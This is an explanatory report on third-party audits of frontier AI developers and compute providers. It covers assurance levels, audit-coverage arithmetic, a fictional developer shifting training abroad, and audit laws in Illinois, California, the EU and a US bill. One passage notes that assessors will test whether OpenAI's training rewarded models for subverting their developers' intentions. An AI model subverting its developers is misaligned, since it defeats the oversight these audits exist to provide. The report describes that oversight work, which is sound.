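# Third-party audits of AI developers and compute providers: what they cover, and how coverage holds when training or compute moves

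## What an audit of an AI developer or compute provider is

In a third-party audit of an AI company, an independent body checks the company's claims and practices against a standard, using information that the company does not publish, such as internal test results, training logs and interviews with staff. Companies that train AI models can undergo such audits, as can companies that own or rent out the data centres used for training. Accountancy, aviation and food production have had comparable checks for decades. AI audits are newer, largely voluntary and concentrated on a few developers.

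Auditors can examine only the companies, sites and activities that a law, contract or voluntary promise names. A developer can move its training outside that scope by shifting it to another provider, another country or another unit of its own corporate group. Auditors may then see a smaller share of the work even if every audit ends in a pass.

### Who trains the models and who owns the machines

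A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training runs on thousands of specialised chips connected in a data centre, and the developer often owns neither the chips nor the building. A compute provider owns or operates AI data centres and supplies their computing power ("compute") to others or to its own corporate group.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives estimates for five of the largest developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The suppliers in the last column come mostly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

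| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Fleet of its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google; from 2026 also SpaceX and CoreWeave |
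| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Fleet of its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Fleet of its parent, SpaceX |

AI developers that belong to a large company mostly use that company's own data centres. The others rent, usually from "hyperscalers", the few technology companies with the most computing capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count, though Meta has no cloud business. Dozens of smaller, newer cloud providers, known as neoclouds, specialise in AI. CoreWeave is the largest, and other well-known ones include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Providers also rent capacity from one another. For example, Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI.

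The roles overlap. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with it. A data centre's chips may belong partly to outside investors or to the firm that built it. A single training run can therefore involve an investor, a cloud company, a reseller and a developer, each holding a different part of the records. Ownership figures also don't show where the chips are, because Epoch AI's estimates, as of early 2026, omit the country, and American hyperscalers fairly often build abroad.

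People can disagree about what counts as even one developer's activity. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on compute that Epoch AI estimates is up to roughly a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI may have no operational control over those machines. Someone tracking where OpenAI's models run would have to count them, but would leave them out when assessing where OpenAI could train a new model.

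### How large a training run is

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the usual measure of a training run is the total number of them. An H100 can perform 1,979 teraFLOP per second at 8-bit precision, or about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations each second, on paper. Real training gets only part of that speed. Take an invented run on 10,000 such chips that lasts 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) and achieves 40% of the paper speed:

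10,000 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

The total covers all the computing in a run, wherever it is done. Twenty thousand chips would reach it in 45 days, and two data centres in different countries could each do half the work. The total is also small compared with what a large developer's chips can do. On the estimate above, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do this much work in about half a day, or about 0.14% of a year, if one run could use them all. An auditor who wants to rule out an undeclared run of this size therefore has to account for nearly all of the developer's computing.

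### Audit, evaluation, verification and certification

In AI, an evaluation usually means a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack or whether it deceives its users. Verification means confirming one specific claim, such as a company's figure for the FLOP used in a training run. An audit is broader and may include both. The auditor examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, then gives outsiders a reasoned degree of confidence that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

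Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. An audit can end in a certificate, but it can also end in a list of faults. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, similarly treats an audit as broader than a "conformity assessment", the demonstration that specified requirements are met.

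Companies also audit themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how an internal audit team could give a developer's board assurance about how the company manages severe risks. Such a team may have excellent access, but it works for the company, so its findings cannot replace a third party's.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of a third-party audit. Under this definition, outside auditors use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The standards are needed because a developer that claims only to have "thought about safety" would pass an audit that checked only its claims.

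This is a proposal by advocates. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, which he describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as more a think tank that promotes such audits than an auditor. Some of his co-authors work at organisations that assess AI models. In their judgement, frontier AI auditing as they define it did not exist at the end of 2025.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are their rough estimates.

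| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can support | What can still escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | No glaring faults in the system examined | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems and training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside the models, records of compute allocation, interviews across departments | The company followed its policies in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
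| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, logs and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true of the company as a whole | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying to deceive | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

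The levels in the table differ in how much auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they trust most of what the company says. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests, but still assume that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively misleading them. At AAL-3, they can detect an undisclosed major training run, but only if there is adequate compute accounting. Compute accounting means matching the computing work a data centre could have done with the work its operator and customers declare.

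Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They counted the research group METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026 and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if heavy investment came soon. The two levels within reach are the ones at which a hidden training run can go unnoticed, so an AAL-2 audit does not establish that the auditors know about every large model.

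### What auditors examine at a developer

Most large developers have a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests as described and whether the safeguards work, then judge the framework itself against law and good practice.

Auditors compare a company's written policy with records of its decisions, such as release checklists, minutes and emails approving exceptions. They also ask staff what happens when a deadline is near. They may find that the company has a good rule for stopping a release but that no one has ever used it.

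Internal use of models needs separate attention because the public never sees it. Developers keep many models at once, including unreleased research versions, variants for particular customers, and tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors correctly find the flagship product under control but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. One of their examples is a custom model whose developer has transferred its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a data centre the customer controls.

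Security audits face the same problem. A developer may guard its public service well but leave its weight storage or training machines exposed. A thief who copies the weights can then run the model without any of the safeguards. At least two frontier companies have lost research secrets to theft.

### What auditors could examine at a compute provider

Brundage and colleagues wrote their framework for developers, and they treat computing hardware as something a developer uses. But when a developer rents that hardware, the provider holds much of the evidence about it. An audit of the provider could cover four subjects.

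An audit of a compute provider starts with who rents the chips, who owns that company, and whether it is renting on someone else's behalf. The auditor would use records from the provider's know-your-customer (KYC) checks and test whether those checks work.

Capacity is how many chips the provider has, of which kind and where. An auditor can use a data hall's power supply to help check the declared number. In Epoch AI's model, an H100 with its share of server equipment needs about 1,450 watts, so a hall that supplies 100 megawatts to such servers can power roughly 69,000 H100s. If the provider declared only 40,000, the auditor should ask why, though the hall may simply be half empty.

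It is harder to audit how compute was used. A provider can see which customer had which machines and for how long, but it may not be able to see what the customer computed. The auditor would compare the provider's allocation logs with the customer's list of training runs and look for hours that neither side explains. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, so the logs will also cover many customers who are unrelated to the audit and have a fair claim to confidentiality.

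Finally, an audit covers physical and information security. Auditors check who can enter the building, who can access the machines remotely, and whether anyone has tampered with the hardware. Conventional security audits of companies are well established, and many of their methods would carry over. However, a site can pass a security audit without the auditors learning which models customers trained there.

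### Depth and reach

An audit's depth is how thoroughly auditors examine a subject, and its reach is which subjects they examine. The assurance levels mostly measure depth, but they also reflect reach to some extent, since an AAL-1 audit concerns one system, while an AAL-3 audit presumptively covers all of a company's activities. Brundage and colleagues discuss separately which companies should face an audit, and they leave that question largely open.

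On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi. The team will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be redacted, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

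Critics said the assessors had too little access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messaging system, and said that only two appeared to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses whom they may interview. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

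These are fair objections, but the audits would cover the same things even if OpenAI met every one. METR's two assessments focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Apollo will see selected models. None of the four assignments, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, covers the data centres that OpenAI rents.

Suppose a fictional developer, Tarn, trains its models in a data centre rented from a large cloud company in its home country. Auditors spend five months repeating a sample of Tarn's safety tests, reading its release decisions, interviewing its staff and inspecting the data centre. Their report is favourable and correct. The following spring, a foreign subsidiary of Tarn rents 10,000 chips abroad from a small cloud company, which has leased half of them from someone else. Ninety days later, Tarn has trained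 its next model on those chips. The audit report is still on Tarn's website and still accurate about the old site, but it does not cover the new chips or the new model.

- Which of Tarn's activities ought the auditors to have covered, and what share did they cover before and after the move?
- Does a subsidiary with no customers and no revenue fall under any duty to undergo an audit?
- Must the foreign provider find out who stands behind the subsidiary, and does anyone check that it has?
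- Did Tarn leave to avoid the auditors, or because chips were available sooner abroad, and should the answer matter?
- What sign of the move could an outsider have noticed, and how soon?
- Could the original audit duty have followed the model to its new site?
- Who has the right to inspect a data centre in another country, and who has the staff to do it?

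## Listing the activity that should be audited and measuring how much is

To find out how much of Tarn's work the auditors missed after the move, a regulator needs a separate figure called audit coverage, which is the share of the activity auditors should examine that they actually examine.

Measuring audit coverage starts with a list of all the activity that should be audited, whether or not a law or contract requires it yet. A regulator who lists only the companies named in the law will calculate 100% coverage once each has been audited, however much of the activity happens elsewhere.

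### What to count

The list can count companies, models, training runs, chips or compute used, and the choice can completely change the measured share under audit. Suppose that, during the 90 days after Tarn's move, the old data centre also holds 10,000 chips, runs at half load and serves Tarn's existing model, all under audit. The new site runs at full load without an audit.

| Unit | Under audit | Total | Coverage |
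|---|---|---|---|
| Companies (the whole group as one) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Models | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Large training runs | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Chips | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Compute used, in chip-days | 450,000 | 1,350,000 | 33% |

Companies are the easiest to count, and a law has to assign its duties to someone. But counting them gives a small developer the same weight as OpenAI and leaves out how much of each company the auditors saw. The count also depends on corporate structure. If the regulator treats Tarn's foreign subsidiary as a separate company, the 100% in the table becomes 50%.

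Models are closer to the source of the risk, but outsiders can't list the unreleased versions and customer variants. Counting models also gives a small experimental model the same weight as the flagship.

A regulator that counts training runs can set a minimum size in FLOP, but the count leaves out most of what a developer's chips do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and running finished models for users. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of the total.

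Chips are physical objects with buyers, owners and addresses, so outsiders can estimate how many there are. But a chip looks the same whether it is idle, recommending videos or training a dangerous model. Compute used is a better measure of activity, but developers and providers hold the records. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think companies could fairly easily track how they distribute their compute. They suggest that governments collect these figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Such totals would help in listing the activity that should be audited, but they wouldn't show which company had moved its work.

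For most regimes, the best overall list is probably one of chips, because outsiders can check it, with a separate list of large training runs. The list also needs a lower limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines compute use as "large-scale" when it amounts to what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. Chips under one organisation's control count together wherever they are, so a developer can't stay under the limit by spreading a cluster across ten buildings.

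Baker and colleagues also explain why they account for compute rather than electricity or algorithms. Electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up almost no physical space, so an inspector would have to intrude much further into ordinary life to track either.

### The coverage formula

Let a<sub>i</sub> be the size of activity i, in whatever unit the regulator has chosen. Let x<sub>i</sub> be 1 if auditors examine that activity and 0 if they don't. Then:

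Coverage = Σ(a<sub>i</sub> × x<sub>i</sub>) ÷ Σa<sub>i</sub>

The top of the fraction adds up the audited activity, and the bottom adds up all of it.

Suppose 100 units of activity should be audited, companies have declared 90 of them to the regulator, and auditors examine 72 of those. Coverage is then 80% of the declared activity (72 of 90) but 72% of all the activity that should be audited (72 of 100). The regulator can calculate the 80% from its own files, but it needs an estimate of undeclared activity to calculate the 72%.

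Now 15 units move out of audited sites, and companies start 20 new units outside them.

| | Audited units | All units | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 72 | 100 | 72% |
| After 15 units leave audited sites | 57 | 100 | 57% |
| After 20 new units start elsewhere | 57 | 120 | 47.5% |

The 15-point loss in the second row is due to displacement, which is activity moving from audited to unaudited companies or places. The further 9.5-point loss comes from growth outside the regime, without any activity moving. Every company on the regulator's list still passes its audit, because the auditors find nothing wrong in the 57 units they examine.

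It matters which kind of loss a regulator faces. Displacement may mean that companies are avoiding the audit or that they have found cheaper chips. Growth outside the regime means that the rules for who must be audited are out of date, and treating the companies already on the list more strictly would not help.

The total loss of coverage is 24.5 points in either order, but the split between growth and displacement depends on which is calculated first. If growth comes first, it lowers coverage by 12 points (72 of 120 is 60%) and displacement lowers it by another 12.5. A regulator who publishes the split should therefore use the same order every year.

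A regulator who looks only at declarations will see a much smaller drop in coverage. Suppose nobody declares the 15 displaced units or the 20 new ones. Declared activity falls from 90 units to 75, of which auditors examine 57. The audited share of declared activity falls from 80% to 76%, while true coverage falls from 72% to 47.5%.

Growth of 20% is also low for this industry. AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026). If auditors kept examining the same 72 units while the total rose from 100 to 260, coverage would fall to 28% even if no company moved. In practice, some new capacity would go into audited sites and some would be for work that needs no audit. Still, a list of sites that the regulator draws up once will be badly out of date a year later.

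A steady percentage can mislead too, because it can hide growth in unaudited activity. If a regime goes from auditing 72 of 100 units to auditing 144 of 200, coverage stays at 72% but the unaudited activity doubles, from 28 units to 56. Chan and colleagues call the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets the "oversight gap". Subtracting the audited activity from the activity that should be audited gives a similar measure for audits. A regulator should publish both this gap and the coverage percentage.

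### Reshuffling, and whether to use weights

In reshuffling, sensitive work moves out of audited sites and ordinary work moves in. Suppose 10 of the original 100 units are sensitive work, such as training the most capable models, and all 10 are at audited sites. If the developers swap them with 10 units of ordinary work from unaudited sites, auditors still examine 72 of the 100 units. Coverage is still 72%, but auditors no longer see any of the sensitive work.

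Weights can bring this out. Give each activity a risk weight w<sub>i</sub>, and replace the yes-or-no x<sub>i</sub> with a depth score d<sub>i</sub> between 0 (no audit) and 1 (the deepest audit available):

Weighted coverage = Σ(w<sub>i</sub> × a<sub>i</sub> × d<sub>i</sub>) ÷ Σ(w<sub>i</sub> × a<sub>i</sub>)

Depth is left out for now, so every audited unit scores 1. If sensitive work has a weight of 10 and ordinary work a weight of 1, the total weight is 190. The audited part is 162 before the swap and 72 after it, so weighted coverage falls from 85% to 38%.

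But nobody knows the right weight. With a weight of 2 instead of 10, the same swap lowers coverage from 75% to 65%, which a reader could mistake for a minor decline. A regulator under pressure could choose whichever weight makes coverage look better. Publishing coverage of the sensitive work as a separate figure is safer, and in this case that figure falls from 100% to zero.

Depth scores have the same problem, because any weight given to a limited audit relative to a deep one is a guess. The regulator could instead report coverage at each assurance level, for example that 72% of activity has had at least an AAL-1 audit and 20% at least an AAL-2 audit.

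Producing separate figures still requires knowing which work is sensitive and where it runs. Counting chips or inspecting a data centre only from the outside can't reveal that. The auditors need each site's record of who used the machines and for what, before and after the swap.

### Four checks for finding what the list leaves out

Baker and colleagues wrote their RAND working paper, which had not been through formal peer review, for states that want to verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Their scheme also works as a checklist for audits. Owners of large clusters declare what they own, and users declare what they ran. The verifier then has four things to establish, each of which Tarn could fail in its own way:

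1. The declared uses are described accurately. Tarn might report a training run at a third of its real size.
2. The declared uses have the properties that the rules require. Tarn might describe a run honestly but skip a safety test that the model needed.
3. The declared clusters hide no large undeclared uses. Tarn might log 3,000 chips at its old site as idle while they train another model.
4. No large undeclared clusters exist. Tarn's rented chips abroad would be one if nobody had reported them. A hidden cluster can also sit inside a data centre that the verifier already knows about.

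If all four statements are true, every large use of AI compute complies with the rules. Checking accuracy and required properties improves auditors' findings about the declared activity. The searches for hidden uses and hidden clusters complete the denominator of the coverage fraction. In the 100-unit example, only those searches could find the 10 undeclared units.

Most AI audits so far deal only with accuracy and required properties, mainly because of how they begin. The developer invites the auditors and gives them a list of models, and the contract covers those models. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors follow this pattern. Evidence of a hidden use is often in the compute provider's logs, and evidence of a hidden cluster may be with a company that has no connection to the auditors.

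Ruling out undeclared runs takes far more work than checking declared ones. Auditors can test the accuracy of a declaration by repeating a sample of the declared computation, but to show that no run was left out, they have to account for nearly all of a developer's computing. The techniques for finding undeclared compute are also much less mature than those for testing models.

This imbalance matters because a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Suppose auditors would catch a false description 90% of the time, a missing safety test 90% of the time, a hidden use 50% of the time and a hidden cluster 5% of the time. A developer that wants to break the rules will use a hidden cluster and face a 5% chance of being caught. Raising the two 90% figures to 99% would not change that chance.

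Baker and colleagues note that this reasoning assumes a violator can choose the easiest route. A hidden cluster is expensive, and a company might prefer to take a larger risk at a site it already has. The argument also fits deliberate cheating better than displacement. Tarn may have rented abroad for ordinary commercial reasons and might say so if asked. In that case, its new cluster is missing from the list only because no rule required anyone to declare it, and a reporting duty would help more than investigation.

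A violator can also combine routes. If the limit for a "large" use is 4,000 chips, Tarn could hide 3,000 at a declared site and 3,000 in an undeclared cluster. Neither search would be designed to find a group that small, though the two groups total 6,000 chips. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each search at half the overall limit. With a limit of 2,000 chips, both of Tarn's groups would be large enough to look for, and any two groups below that limit would total less than 4,000.

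### What public data can fill in today

A regulator without reporting powers can still roughly estimate the total. Epoch AI publishes the most useful figures. It uses chip sales, company accounts, customs records and satellite images to estimate how much compute exists and who controls it. The number of audited chips has to come from the auditors.

| Question | Latest estimate | Main uncertainty |
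|---|---|---|
| How much AI compute exists? | About 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Most sales estimates have a 90% range spanning a factor of about two |
| Who owns it? | Five US companies 71%, including Google at about 25%; Chinese companies just over 5% (end of 2025) | Leaves out smuggled chips; many owners grouped as "Other" |
| Where is it? | United States 72%, China about 10% (chips since 2022) | Relies on customs records, which smugglers evade |
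| How much is at sites on a public list? | 45% (November 2026) | 90% range of 30–78% |
| How much do the five large developers use? | About 6.1 million H100-equivalents (December 2025) | Wide range for each developer |

Auditors who examined every machine the five developers use would reach roughly 30% of the world's AI compute. The developers' total is the sum of Epoch AI's separate medians. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) implies a world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents, because it puts Google's holdings at around 5 million and a quarter of the world's compute.

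That 30% isn't necessarily a poor result, because much of the remainder needs no audit of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google and Meta, for instance, use many chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. But a company can reassign a chip from advertisements to model training, so a regulator that leaves such chips off the list needs a way to learn when their use changes. Otherwise, it will be exposed to reshuffling within a single company.

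The shares by owner and by country are similar but count different sets of chips. A law covering every data centre on US soil could reach at most about 72% of the compute in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A law covering the five big US owners could reach about 71%, including their data centres abroad, but would miss other companies' chips in the United States. A developer could avoid the first law by renting from Amazon in another country, or the second by renting from a smaller provider in the same city.

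China is the hardest country to measure. Its ownership share of just over 5% excludes smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated Epoch AI's figures for China as lower bounds, partly because little information about the country's computing infrastructure is available.

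Auditors can get the addresses of individual data centres from Epoch AI's list, but not from location and ownership shares. In November 2025, the list had 13 large US sites and covered about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, it had 86 sites and covered 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The rapid growth of the list can mislead anyone measuring coverage. If a regulator adds up the listed sites each year, a data centre that researchers have only just found will look newly built. The regulator should record when each site began operating as well as when it joined the list, and correct earlier totals when researchers find an old site.

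Estimates for single sites are rough as well. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images, uses them to estimate how much power the computers can draw, and infers the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the power estimate within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Some Amazon buildings that can house tens of thousands of chips have no obvious external cooling.

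Knowing a site's size doesn't show who is using it, and rental deals are often secret. The user may also not be the owner. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. If one audit covers SpaceXAI's sites and another covers Anthropic's compute, adding their totals would count those chips twice. The simplest remedy is to list each chip once, under its site, with its owner and user.

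With errors this large, a regulator should publish coverage as a range. In the 100-unit example, if the regulator knows about the 90 declared units but can only estimate that there are between 5 and 40 undeclared ones, coverage is between 55% (72 of 130) and 76% (72 of 95). Changes from year to year may be more reliable than the level, because an error in the method will often push both years' figures in the same direction. But if the estimate of undeclared activity also changed, even a 15-point drop could be hard to distinguish from error.

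The public data would also probably miss Tarn. Its 10,000 chips abroad would need about 14.5 megawatts if they were H100s, and Epoch AI warns that it is missing many data centres below 100 megawatts. The chips would make up about 0.05% of the world's AI compute, so even a complete count would barely change when Tarn left. The separate list of large training runs would show the move immediately, but only if Tarn or its provider had to report the run.

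## Bringing developers under audit

No US law yet gives auditors a right to examine a developer such as Tarn. Illinois will be the first state to grant one, starting in 2028. Other governments have passed laws about safety documents, model testing or the auditors themselves. Congress is considering a bill, and several companies have made promises. These measures differ in their audit trigger, the fact that brings a company under audit. The trigger largely determines whether the duty still applies when a developer moves its computing.

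### Illinois and the first audit duty

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Its audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", which is a company that meets two tests:

- It trains, or initiates the training of, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.
- Together with its affiliates, it had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

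Such a company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the part of the act on safety frameworks, which requires it to publish a framework and comply with it, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

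The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The act mentions materials but not staff or computer systems, so an auditor who wants interviews may have to negotiate for them. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted report. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026), skipping the audit can cost a company up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after.

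The developer writes much of the standard it is audited against. Its framework has to describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, but the act doesn't set those thresholds. A developer can pass the audit by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

The audit clause applies to the company and doesn't refer to where training takes place, so a developer that rents from another cloud company or trains abroad must still be audited. But a separate clause requires a large frontier developer to register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, reads the Illinois, California and New York laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. It is unclear whether the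 Illinois law covers a developer that trains abroad and never offers its model in Illinois.

Tarn might escape the Illinois law simply because its training run is too small. If its rented chips match those in the hypothetical run described earlier, they would perform about 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, which is below the Illinois limit of 10<sup>26</sup> wherever the chips are. To reach the limit, Tarn would have to extend the run to about 146 days or add about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of later training.

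A legal duty can also still apply after a developer moves its training, even if auditors never examine the new location. The Illinois act doesn't require auditors to visit data centres or to compare a developer's computing with its list of training runs. The registration form must give the company's names, Illinois offices, main owners and contact people. It need not list data centres or cloud providers, although the state agency that runs the register may ask for more. An auditor who is unaware of Tarn's foreign subsidiary won't know to request its files.

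### California and New York

California has begun regulating AI auditors but does not yet require audits. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire one. If a developer is sued over harm from its model, it can point to an audit, which the court must treat as relevant but not conclusive.

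The other law, AB 1405, prohibits unregistered people from selling or conducting certain AI audits from 2029, according to CalMatters. The prohibition covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to a second law-firm summary, also on Mondaq (2026), auditors must keep their reports for ten years and may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. Each report must describe the audit's limitations. This would help a regulator measure coverage if auditors listed the sites they did not see.

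Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, brought forward the preparations for both laws. The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for the opening of the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026, developed with national experts, on whether verifiers should work on site at frontier developers and check their safety frameworks. If California adopted those ideas as requirements, it would have an audit regime as well as a supply of qualified auditors. Until then, developers have no Californian audit duty that they could avoid by moving their computing.

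New York's RAISE Act also does not require audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts it on this point with the Illinois act, which was partly modeled on it. The RAISE Act requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The office that implements the rules is part of the state's financial regulator, according to bill text from the New York State Senate.

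An early version of the New York bill, introduced in the State Senate in 2025, had a useful rule for models that move between companies. Whoever acquired all the intellectual property rights in a model would also have taken on the developer's duties, so a company could not have ended those duties by selling the model to a newcomer. But the rule did not cover partial sales, in which the buyer might do all the further training while the seller kept a small share of the rights.

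### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk". This threshold is a tenth of the American figure, and Tarn's new model would use about six times as much compute. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes.

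The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the systemic risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The act doesn't require a yearly audit by a third party. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply, and signatories also commit to using independent outside evaluators unless their model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

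These are mostly checks on models rather than audits of companies. They still apply after a change of cloud provider or country, as long as the model is on sale in the EU. They are weaker for models that developers never sell. The act's recitals exclude models used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether a developer could rely on that exclusion for an unreleased model that helps its researchers build the next product.

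### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would create the most demanding audits of any of these instruments. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the bill. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Conditions | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
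| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | None required, but must publish a report with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, with affiliates | Annual audit of compliance with its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, with affiliates | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

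The annual audit would resemble the one in Illinois, but auditors would have an explicit right of access to records, staff and systems. A new Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company couldn't write itself an easy standard.

The verifier's task is harder because it must judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds. Two competent verifiers could reasonably disagree, since they can check from records whether a company ran a test but not whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of disaster.

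The duties would apply to any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model above the limit. A company that moved to a foreign data centre would still have these duties. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a substantial change to a very large developer's "operations". A move to a new provider might count, though the bill doesn't define "operations". As in Illinois, the registration form lists offices and owners but not data centres.

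The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the Illinois, California and New York laws as targets. Obernolte argues for one national rule because he says companies can't work with 50 different ones, the Los Angeles Times reported in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*. Some companies could lose audit coverage. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue but only $300 million in AI spending over three years would no longer need an audit under Illinois law and wouldn't need a federal one either.

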